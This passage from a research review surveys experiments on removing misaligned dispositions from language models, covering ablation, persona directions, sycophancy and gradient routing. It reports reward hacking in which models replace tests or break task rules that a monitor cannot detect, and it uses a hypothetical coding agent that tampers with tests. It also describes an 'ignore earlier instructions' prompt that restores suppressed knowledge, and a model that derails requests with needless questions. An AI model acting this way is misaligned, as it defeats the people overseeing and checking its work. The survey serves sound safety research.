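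Superficial features of the data can also distort measurements of removal. In experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A fall in misalignment after an edit could have a similarly superficial cause, so researchers need to compare the edit with a matched control.

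### Replacing five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used such controls to test whether a few attention heads produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each model, they proceeded as follows:

1. They used 50 questions with paired answers to find the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers.
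2. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards that direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers.
3. They selected the five heads that moved it most.
4. They let the fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced those five heads' outputs with the ones the original model would produce for the same text.

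An AI judge scored the answers. Each condition had 144 answers, 16 for each of nine questions.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and every selected set did better than all ten. The advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points in the medical model (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2), 42.8 points in the financial model (31.9 to 53.9) and 31.5 points in the sports model (19.7 to 44.7). The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so the edit did not work by making the text incoherent.

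The original model's output lacks the new behaviour, so using it as the replacement is less likely to cause spoofing than using zeros. Copying heads into the original model one at a time is also a restoration test, so it can find redundant heads.

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted these heads' outputs from one model to another, the transplanted outputs recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in each model, which fits the idea of a shared mechanism. However, all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice datasets.

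The edit left about 59% of the misalignment in the medical model and about a quarter in the financial and sports models, most likely because of a parallel pathway. When Haseeb and Tahir copied all five heads together into the original model, the activation moved towards the misalignment direction by 0.016, 0.042 and 0.038 in the medical, financial and sports cases, compared with 0.076, 0.087 and 0.073 under full fine-tuning. The five heads reproduced only about 22%, 48% and 52% of the shift, and the medical model, with the lowest share, also kept the most misalignment. Fine-tuning had also changed the MLPs and the other heads, which could account for the rest of the shift.

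Haseeb and Tahir do not present the five heads as a complete circuit. They used only nine questions, and all of the paired answers came from the medical model. On a separate check of 30 mathematics questions, the number of correct answers changed by at most one in each model, but 30 questions are too few to rule out other damage.

### Blocking the signal during training and after it

The timing of an edit can matter as much as its target. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answer through the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described character. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random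 ones would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice and deleted these directions from its activations, either throughout training or only afterwards:

| Directions deleted | Effect on misaligned answers | Effect of deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% remained misaligned |
| Only after training, as the model wrote | Fell by 36% of their original rate | No reduction |

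Prevention was complete, but the result is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the broader disposition. The experiment did not test whether the deletion also removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

About 64% of the misalignment survived the later deletion. Nadaf notes that it is unclear from the measurement whether other routes carried the surviving misalignment or the edit was too weak. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 17% to 52%.

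An attempt to remove the disposition from the weights is a clearer case of an imprecise edit. Nadaf deleted the same directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but the model still became misaligned at the same strength of injected signal. About 97% of the signal Nadaf extracted from the edited model lay in the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. The directions visible in the activations barely overlapped with the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. A related edit subtracted only 0.3% of the total weight change. These failures provide little evidence about parallel pathways, because the edits barely changed the first pathway.

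In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) provide stronger evidence for alternative pathways. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning on bad advice, starting from the original model, with a penalty whenever training pushed these features towards misalignment.

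Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the features found with financial advice still let models learn the narrow bad advice, and it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other datasets, including one that taught models to write vulnerable code. This is some evidence against the sharp division between advice and code that Li and colleagues describe, although the two studies used different models and a set of 20 features can cover more than a single direction.

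Misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- **The features had changed their meaning.** The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.
- **Later layers had learned to bypass the block.** The researchers prevented all layers after layer 20 from changing during training, and misalignment still returned.
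- **Other directions at or before layer 20 had taken over.** When the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations of each newly written token with the original model's, misalignment disappeared. A new search also found further features in the same layer that could control it. Blocking both sets during training kept misalignment lower.

The third explanation fits best, which makes this the clearest case of a parallel pathway among these studies. The pathway may not have been active from the start. Training kept rewarding bad advice while penalising one way of representing it, so the network had many chances to develop another. A network whose weights no longer change could not develop a new pathway this way.

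The result can also depend on the kind of edit. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. Deleting a direction removes the activation's component along it, whereas pushing against the direction can leave a value that the model would never normally have.

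### A habit of asking instead of answering

Some dispositions arise in ordinary training without any harmful data. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, which the paper calls derailing.

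Jalal-Kamali looked for a direction associated with derailed responses in the activations just before the model began to respond. He averaged the activations that led to a derailed response, averaged the rest, and took the difference. He computed the direction from half of the requests, then deleted it at every layer while the model responded to the other half. He then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment.

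| Test requests | Derailed, unedited | Derailed, direction deleted | Derailed, random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Deleting the random direction changed the wording of most responses, so the control edit did have an effect. Adding the direction instead of deleting it raised the derailing rate from 40% to 86%, and a push of the same size in the opposite direction reduced the rate to zero. That push was about as large as the activation, so it could have overwhelmed other pathways without removing them.

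Over both halves, 14 of the original 44 cases remained, and an imprecise edit could explain some of them. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both are noisy estimates of one true direction and their errors are unrelated, each has a similarity of about √0.82 ≈ 0.91 to that direction. Deleting an estimate then leaves about

1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.18

of whatever later layers read along the true direction. More examples should reduce this error.

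Some of the remaining questions may also be a different behaviour, since a person might ask for details about an ambiguous request without objecting to it. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses, predicted which requests would lead to derailing with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for a probe on the large model. The small model's activations could reflect only the requests, so the wording of a request, including its ambiguity, explains part of the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali did not test for a parallel pathway. Training a new probe after the deletion would show whether a linear signal remained.

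Researchers first described refusal using a single direction and later using several, as in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Sycophancy as several behaviours

A single name can hide several mechanisms. People use "sycophancy" for a model that agrees with a user's mistakes and for one that flatters the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviours share a representation. They compared three kinds of response:

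- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a user's false claim although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally.
- **Genuine agreement:** the model agrees with a claim that is true.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Editing an early layer to stop agreement with false claims could therefore also stop agreement with true ones, while an edit in the middle layers could be more selective.

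The researchers then added or subtracted each direction as the model answered. Averaged over the layers, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. For praise, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Steering was also selective, though less so, on harder questions based on common misconceptions.

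These results show that the behaviours can vary independently, but not that they can be removed. The unedited model almost never agreed with false claims in the main test, so the researchers increased sycophantic agreement rather than removing it.

They also deleted the subspace for each behaviour and checked whether its direction could still identify the behaviour. Accuracy fell to about chance for the deleted behaviour, but this was nearly guaranteed because they reused the deleted directions instead of training a new probe. The directions for the other behaviours still identified those behaviours in the later layers, which is more informative.

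An edit based on examples of flattery could therefore remove flattery completely and still leave a model that accepts false claims. A researcher who measured "sycophancy" as one score would see only a partial drop and might start looking for backup heads. Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer sycophancy as if it were one behavior. A direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with several of the separate directions, so it shifts each of them somewhat without matching any exactly.

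### How compact a disposition can be

Some broad dispositions depend heavily on a small part of a network. The OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o searched a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most influential, which represents what they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to their original rates.

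Steering is weaker evidence than deletion, however, because a feature can control a behaviour without being its only source. Suppose two pathways each add 3 to a score, and the model misbehaves whenever the total exceeds 2. Deleting one pathway leaves a total of 3, so the misbehaviour continues. Steering that pathway to −3 brings the total to 0 and stops the misbehaviour, even though the other pathway is unchanged.

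A direction can also produce a behaviour when added but make no difference when deleted. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction that, when added, makes language models express distress. Deleting it left most of the models' ordinary responses to hostile messages unchanged. The models may not have been using the direction in those conversations. The paper also notes that deletion would have no visible effect if pain influenced behaviour only through channels that the model keeps out of its text.

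The experiment on derailing provides the best evidence from deletion that a disposition can be compact. Removing one direction out of 8,192 eliminated about two thirds of the behaviour on requests that the researcher had not used to find that direction. The result held when he swapped the halves used for finding and testing, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. Replacing five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two of Haseeb and Tahir's three models. In these cases, a researcher could greatly weaken the disposition without first finding every component that contributes to it. But the remaining third or quarter of a dangerous behaviour could still be too much, and it may be harder to find because it is spread over more components.

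### Goals that arose without anyone planning them

The experiments that come closest to removing a drive mostly concern dispositions that researchers created for study. Emergent misalignment is unplanned in the sense that a model trained on bad medical advice can also give harmful answers about money, which the training did not require. But the researchers chose the training data to produce it, knew when it began, and had the original model for comparison. A developer who suspected that an agent had acquired an unwanted drive during ordinary training might have no version of the agent without the drive.

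None of these experiments removed an unplanned goal. The clearest example of such a goal is the maze agent's attraction to the top-right corner, and subtracting its vector did not weaken it. Derailing did arise in a released model, but asking clarifying questions is a habit, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model asks them to achieve something else.

They also did not try to remove a hidden objective that researchers had planted. That test would be easier to interpret because the researchers would know the objective and could look for it in situations the edit had not covered. Even if the method succeeded, it might not work on a goal that developed gradually alongside a network's other abilities, since a planted objective may occupy fewer components.

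## Edits that cover every pathway, and tests of whether they worked

If a behaviour survives an edit through a parallel pathway, researchers need to widen the edit rather than refine it. They can remove several components together, remove a direction from every layer, or alternate between editing and searching for remaining pathways. Developers who control the training can also confine a drive to a removable part of the network as it forms, or train a fresh network on the edited one's outputs.

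### Removing several pathways at once

Joint ablation removes a primary set of components and their backups in the same edit. The researcher has to identify both and leave out any components that counteract them, so joint ablation usually follows a search such as conditional co-ablation. The main weakness of joint ablation is that it covers only what the search found. For example, GPT-2 small still usually chose the correct name without its name mover heads and their documented backups.

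An edit to the weights can cover components that the researcher has not identified. Suppose that a drive's signal lies along a direction r of length 1 in the residual stream. Each attention head and MLP writes to the stream by multiplying some vector x by a weight matrix W, so its output is Wx. The edit replaces every such matrix with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

The new output has no component along r, because rᵀr = 1 and so rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − rᵀWx = 0 for any x. For example, let r = (1, 0) and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the input (1, 1), which used to produce (3, 3), now produces (0, 3). The edit must also cover the embedding matrix, which writes the first vector for each token, and any constant terms that a layer adds. To remove several directions, researchers make them the columns of a matrix R, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others,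 and use W′ = W − RRᵀW.

This edit silences a dormant backup as well as an active component, if both write along r. It also prevents later layers from writing along r again. But they can still write the same information along another direction, so the researcher needs to train a new probe on the edited model to check for it.

A concept's direction may also differ between layers. *The Pain Axis* compares several ways of deleting a pain-related direction from language models. Projecting one direction out of the weights reduced the activations along it to zero at every layer. Removing a subspace built from the directions in neighbouring layers brought them close to zero. But when the researchers deleted a different direction at each layer as the model ran, the measured signal fell by only about 40%, because the deleted directions did not line up with the one they measured. Researchers should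 therefore measure what remains after an edit. Nadaf's edit to a misaligned model's weights failed this check.

### Editing, searching and editing again

A backup may become visible only after an edit, so one search may not be enough. The researcher can search the edited network again, add any backups found to the edit, and repeat until no more turn up. Iterative nullspace projection does this for directions within one layer.

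Suppose that three components of a coding agent contribute to a score, and the agent tampers with tests whenever the score exceeds 1:

- A always supplies 4.
- B supplies 1 while A is present and 3 once A is gone.
- C supplies 0 while A or B is present and 2 once both are gone.

In each round, the researcher ablates every remaining component separately, measures how far the score falls, and permanently removes the component with the largest effect.

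| Removed so far | Score | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 + 0 = 3 | – | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | – | – | – |

A researcher who searched only the intact network would find and delete A and B, leaving a score of 2, which is enough for the agent to keep tampering. C has no measurable effect until the third search.

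The loop needs a stopping rule. A reasonable one has two conditions:

1. On new test situations, the score is no higher than in a comparable network without the drive.
2. A fresh search finds no component whose removal lowers the score by more than removing a random component does.

The second condition is not enough, because ablating one component at a time misses exact copies. If B and C could each keep the score at 3 alone after A's removal, the search would find neither, but the score would show that the edit was unfinished. The researcher could then look for the copies with restoration tests. The first condition can also mislead, because a fourth component might be active only in situations the researcher didn't test. The researcher also needs to limit damage to other abilities, since a loop that runs long enough will stop any behaviour by destroying the network.

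Ustaomeroglu and Qu carried out one round of such a loop. After misalignment returned, they searched for further features and blocked the new features along with the original ones. Repeated searches are quick for single-token tasks, but searches for a drive would take far longer if every measurement required the agent to complete a task.

### Confining a drive during training

All these edits start from a finished network, so the researcher must find where training put the drive. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the developer choose the location in advance. Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error on an example. With gradient routing, examples of unwanted content change only the weights in a designated region, which the developer deletes after training.

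Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of this on biology knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The training treated articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts.
- A tenth of the other articles trained the network with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
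- The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

After the researchers deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted biology text less well than models trained without the biology articles, even among models with equal general performance. This can happen because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. A filter that removes only biology articles lets the model learn from that material, whereas gradient routing sends part of what the model learns from it to the reserved parts. Gradient routing reduced general performance by about as much as losing 5% of the training compute would.

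Once labelled examples have made a region specialise in a subject, unlabelled examples of the same subject mostly change that region too, an effect Shilov and colleagues call absorption. They measured it in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If a drive behaves the same way, developers would not have to recognise every example of it.

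Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added a small removable module to every MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every model size, deleting modules removed about as much knowledge as leaving their subjects out of training. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model, they labelled only half of the data, then estimated how much of its training an ordinary model would need to match each edited model on the removed subjects. The estimate was 60% for gradient routing and 85% for filtering, with lower figures meaning better removal. They have not tested whether the separation survives later training, such as training to follow instructions.

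*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is closer to a drive than knowledge of virology is. Its version of gradient routing adds two sets of neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A monitor flags some of the hacks during training. Training on flagged attempts changes only the neurons to be deleted, and training on all other attempts changes both sets.

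In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It wrote a solution and the code to test it, and received full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

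| Training | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Penalty for every hack the monitor detects | About 26% |
| Both sets of neurons learn from everything, one set deleted | About 22% |
| Gradient routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | Close to 0% |

The penalty stopped the model from replacing tests, but the model learned to remove the number rule instead, which the monitor could not detect. Gradient routing did not cause this shift, because the monitor never affected the reward. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems after deletion than before training.

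The near-zero rate may partly reflect the task, because a model that already earns full reward by replacing tests gains little from discovering other hacks, and undetectable hacks never became common during training. Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if the deletable neurons learn something from detected hacks that does not extend to undetected ones. The method can also reduce useful performance, because training on honest solutions changes both sets of neurons, and deleting one set discards part of what the model learned from those solutions.

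To use gradient routing, a developer must suspect the drive before the training that creates it and recognise at least some examples of it, so the method can't help with a drive that a network already has.

### Distilling an edited model into a new one

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's pathways and learns only from those outputs. A dormant backup that never affects the outputs should therefore not carry over to the student, even if no one has located it.

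Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's starting weights strongly affect how quickly it relearns a removed ability. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the ability to remove, and trained a comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the comparison model until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model that had imitated the same comparison model learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model did. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

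In practice, developers have no perfect comparison model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used three existing unlearning methods, which further train a model to suppress a capability, and distilled each resulting "teacher" into a fresh "student" network. The students relearned the removed ability more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor. One unlearning method left a model that solved only 62% of the additions and subtractions it was supposed to keep and still solved 6.8% of the multiplications and divisions it was supposed to lose, and its student resisted relearning less than the other students did.

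Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it through distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original network to erase. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network starts again from random weights. A larger α made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had already trained, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% and was no clear improvement on other robust methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that their repair training, which used 0.015% as much text as the original training, was too short.

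Through subliminal learning, distillation can pass a teacher's preference to a student in data that seems unrelated to it. This weakness matters more for drives than for knowledge. For example, if a teacher that prefers a particular animal generates lists of numbers, a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this happens mainly when the two models start from the same weights, so a randomly initialised student would be fairly safe.

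Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences can also pass between models with different starting weights, though usually far more weakly. They compared students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control. Among Pythia students built from the same model as their teacher, the probability of naming the preferred animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Among those with different starting weights and a different order of training data, the median increase was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1 points.

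These teachers actively held the preference, and a teacher might pass on less of its drive after an edit has suppressed it. But if the edit was incomplete, the drive could still influence outputs that look harmless, and a student could learn it from them. A student made by partly erasing a copy of the teacher would probably learn the drive more readily than a fresh network, because it keeps some of the teacher's weights.

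### Whether every pathway has to go

Covering every pathway matters most when each could sustain the behaviour alone, because removing all but one then leaves the behaviour intact. Even a pathway too weak to produce the behaviour matters, because later training could strengthen it. Full coverage also becomes less likely as the number of pathways grows. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each pathway, it has a 73% chance of finding all of them when there are three and a 35% chance when there are ten.

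However, stopping a signal can require removing far fewer components than the number that carry it. Suppose an earlier component, U, sends A, B and C the signal that a test has failed. Removing U stops the signal from reaching any of them. If C also receives the signal directly from the text, the researcher has to remove C as well. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of components that must be removed from a fixed network equals the largest number of routes from input to output that share no components.

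A bottleneck can also come after the carriers, as in Jiang's bracket-counting transformer, where the first layer's heads appeared to write the same signal to shared directions. Projecting r out of every weight matrix relies on such a bottleneck, since it assumes that all the carriers share a direction.

A bottleneck is useful for removing a drive only if few other abilities depend on it. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which training places each of three features in one attention head. Two of the features serve tasks A and B, and the third interferes with task A. The interfering feature has a head to itself with probability 4/9. In that case, deleting the head removes nearly all of the error on task A but makes the error on task B about four times as large.

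Partial suppression is enough for some uses. A researcher who wants to know whether a component matters needs only a clear change in behaviour. A developer might also combine an edit with other safeguards. If an edit reduces tampering from 40% of tasks to 4% and a monitor catches nine tenths of the remaining cases, tampering goes undetected in 0.4% of tasks. This assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching the cases that survive the edit. That assumption failed for the reward penalty in the Qwen3-8B experiment, where the monitor could not detect any of the surviving hacks.

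A wider edit is not necessarily better, because each component or direction added to it increases the risk of damaging other abilities.

### Testing where the behaviour occurred before

A test of removal needs situations in which the unedited model shows the behaviour. The ablation experiment in *The Pain Axis*, first released in September 2026, illustrates why. The researchers projected the pain direction out of the weights of 25 models and gave the edited models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, gaslit or repeatedly rejected them. For comparison, they also ran the unedited models and versions with a fear, negative-emotion or random direction removed instead. In 24 of the 25 models, deleting the pain direction made essentially no difference.

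The edit had removed the direction, but the unedited models had shown no distress in the first place. They mostly agreed with the user or replied that an AI has no feelings. The researchers conclude only that deleting the direction leaves these responses unchanged. Similarly, if a coding agent tampers in 0 of 100 tests both before and after an edit, the result would be the same whether the edit removed the drive or missed it, whereas a fall from 40 to 0 would be informative.

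Gemma 2 2B Instruct was the exception. The unedited model always took the hostile messages seriously. One pain direction came from sentences built on a rigid template and the other from natural sentences. The model treated the hostility as a joke in 6 of 100 replies when the template direction was removed, 17 when the natural one was removed and 26 when both were. It never did so when the fear, negative-emotion or random directions were removed. The pain directions therefore affected how this model responded, but the result doesn't show that the edit removed any distress.

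One way to avoid the problem is to provoke the behaviour. In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks, about half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled a fifth of the hacking examples and used those labels for gradient routing. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without instructions to cheat.

Without the prompt to cheat, almost every method gave a hacking rate below about 5%, so the test could hardly distinguish them. With it, the untrained model and a model trained only on honest examples each hacked in about 30% of tasks. A model with the same removable neurons but no routing hacked in about 80%, while the model trained with gradient routing never hacked. Ward and colleagues trained each model only once, and they note that ignoring a user's instruction to cheat is not always desirable. Still,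 the prompt distinguished a model that had largely lost the tendency to hack from models that only seemed honest without it.

Tests should also vary the context, because an edit may suppress a behaviour only until the prompt changes. *DUET* (2026) describes a model that scored 40.0 on questions about Harry Potter. Instructions not to reveal this knowledge reduced the score to 4.5, but a further prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised it to 37.6. After the researchers used distillation to train the restriction into the weights, the same prompt raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Without that prompt, the two methods would have looked almost equally successful. For a drive, tests should include different tools, longer tasks, other languages and any trigger that might activate it.

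Random controls show how much of a change comes from disturbing the network at all. In *The Pain Axis*, researchers added the pain direction to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B and offered it buttons that promised relief but caused some harm. The model chose the harmful button 44% of the time, compared with 22% under the median of 100 random directions. But 22 of the 100 had at least as much effect as the pain direction. If the researchers had tested only one random direction, they could easily have picked one of those, or one with hardly any effect. Researchers who delete a direction should therefore also compare the edit with many random edits of the same size.

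### Retraining as a test

Even a model that passes all these tests may retain traces of the drive. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model behaved almost exactly like one that had never learned Korean, and only retraining revealed the difference. In a relearning test, the researcher briefly trains the edited model on examples of the removed behaviour, does the same with a similar model that never had it, and compares how quickly they learn. If the edited model learns much faster, some of the original structure probably survived.

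Shilov and colleagues ran this test on models from which they had tried to remove knowledge of biology. They counted the training steps each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
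| Gradient routing, reserved parts deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much retraining as the strictly filtered one. The model trained with gradient routing took as long as the strictly filtered one, but its general performance was slightly worse, which could have slowed its learning. In a comparison with filtered models of equal general performance, the gradient-routing model lost its advantage over the weaker filter later in retraining.

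Ablated concepts can return in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Michelle Lo, Fazl Barez and Shay Cohen reported that after the neurons for a concept were removed, models quickly regained performance with retraining. The concept moved partly to other neurons with related meanings. We would expect something similar after ablating a drive that has potential backups, although their experiments concerned concepts rather than goals.

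Unlearning research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that suppressed knowledge returns easily. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that answered none of the questions about forgotten facts correctly. Retraining on some of the removed material raised accuracy above 60% in the worst case, and even harmless training data restored knowledge in most of the models. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that suppressed the target facts almost completely, but one pass of retraining on those facts weakened the suppression. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports an exception, in which retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised a model's accuracy on questions about images only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

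The result of a relearning test depends on how researchers run it:

- **Training data.** *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text about the forgotten people or things did not restore the answers if it had a different format. Text about other subjects in the same format as the original did. A test that uses only material on the same topic could miss what remains.
- **Training method.** In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), image models that had unlearned something in different ways proved about equally easy to retrain with Adam, a standard training algorithm. The researchers had designed their unlearning method to resist a simpler algorithm that developers seldom use for modern models.
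- **Starting point.** A model that has forgotten less has less to relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares two methods at equal levels of forgetting. The method that also edits the minor components of the activations, along which they vary least, still recovered less. This suggests that edits to only the most prominent directions can leave useful traces in the others.
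- **General damage.** A broken model also relearns slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two with targeted edits regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only if the model still learns other things at a normal speed.

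To apply the test to the coding agent, a researcher would train the edited agent on tasks that reward tampering, along with a similar agent that never had the drive. The researcher should also train both agents on an unrelated habit, to check that the edit has not slowed learning in general. If the edited agent starts tampering after 50 steps and the other after 350, the edit probably left much of the drive in place. This would be a serious warning for a developer who planned to keep training the agent, but it would not mean that the drive was still affecting the agent's behaviour, or that it would return if the weights never changed again.

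A developer may not have a comparison agent that lacks the drive. An earlier version of the same agent could serve if it predates the drive, but it would also lack other skills that make tampering easier to learn. The edited agent might then relearn tampering faster than the earlier version because it is better at programming, even if the edit had removed the drive completely.
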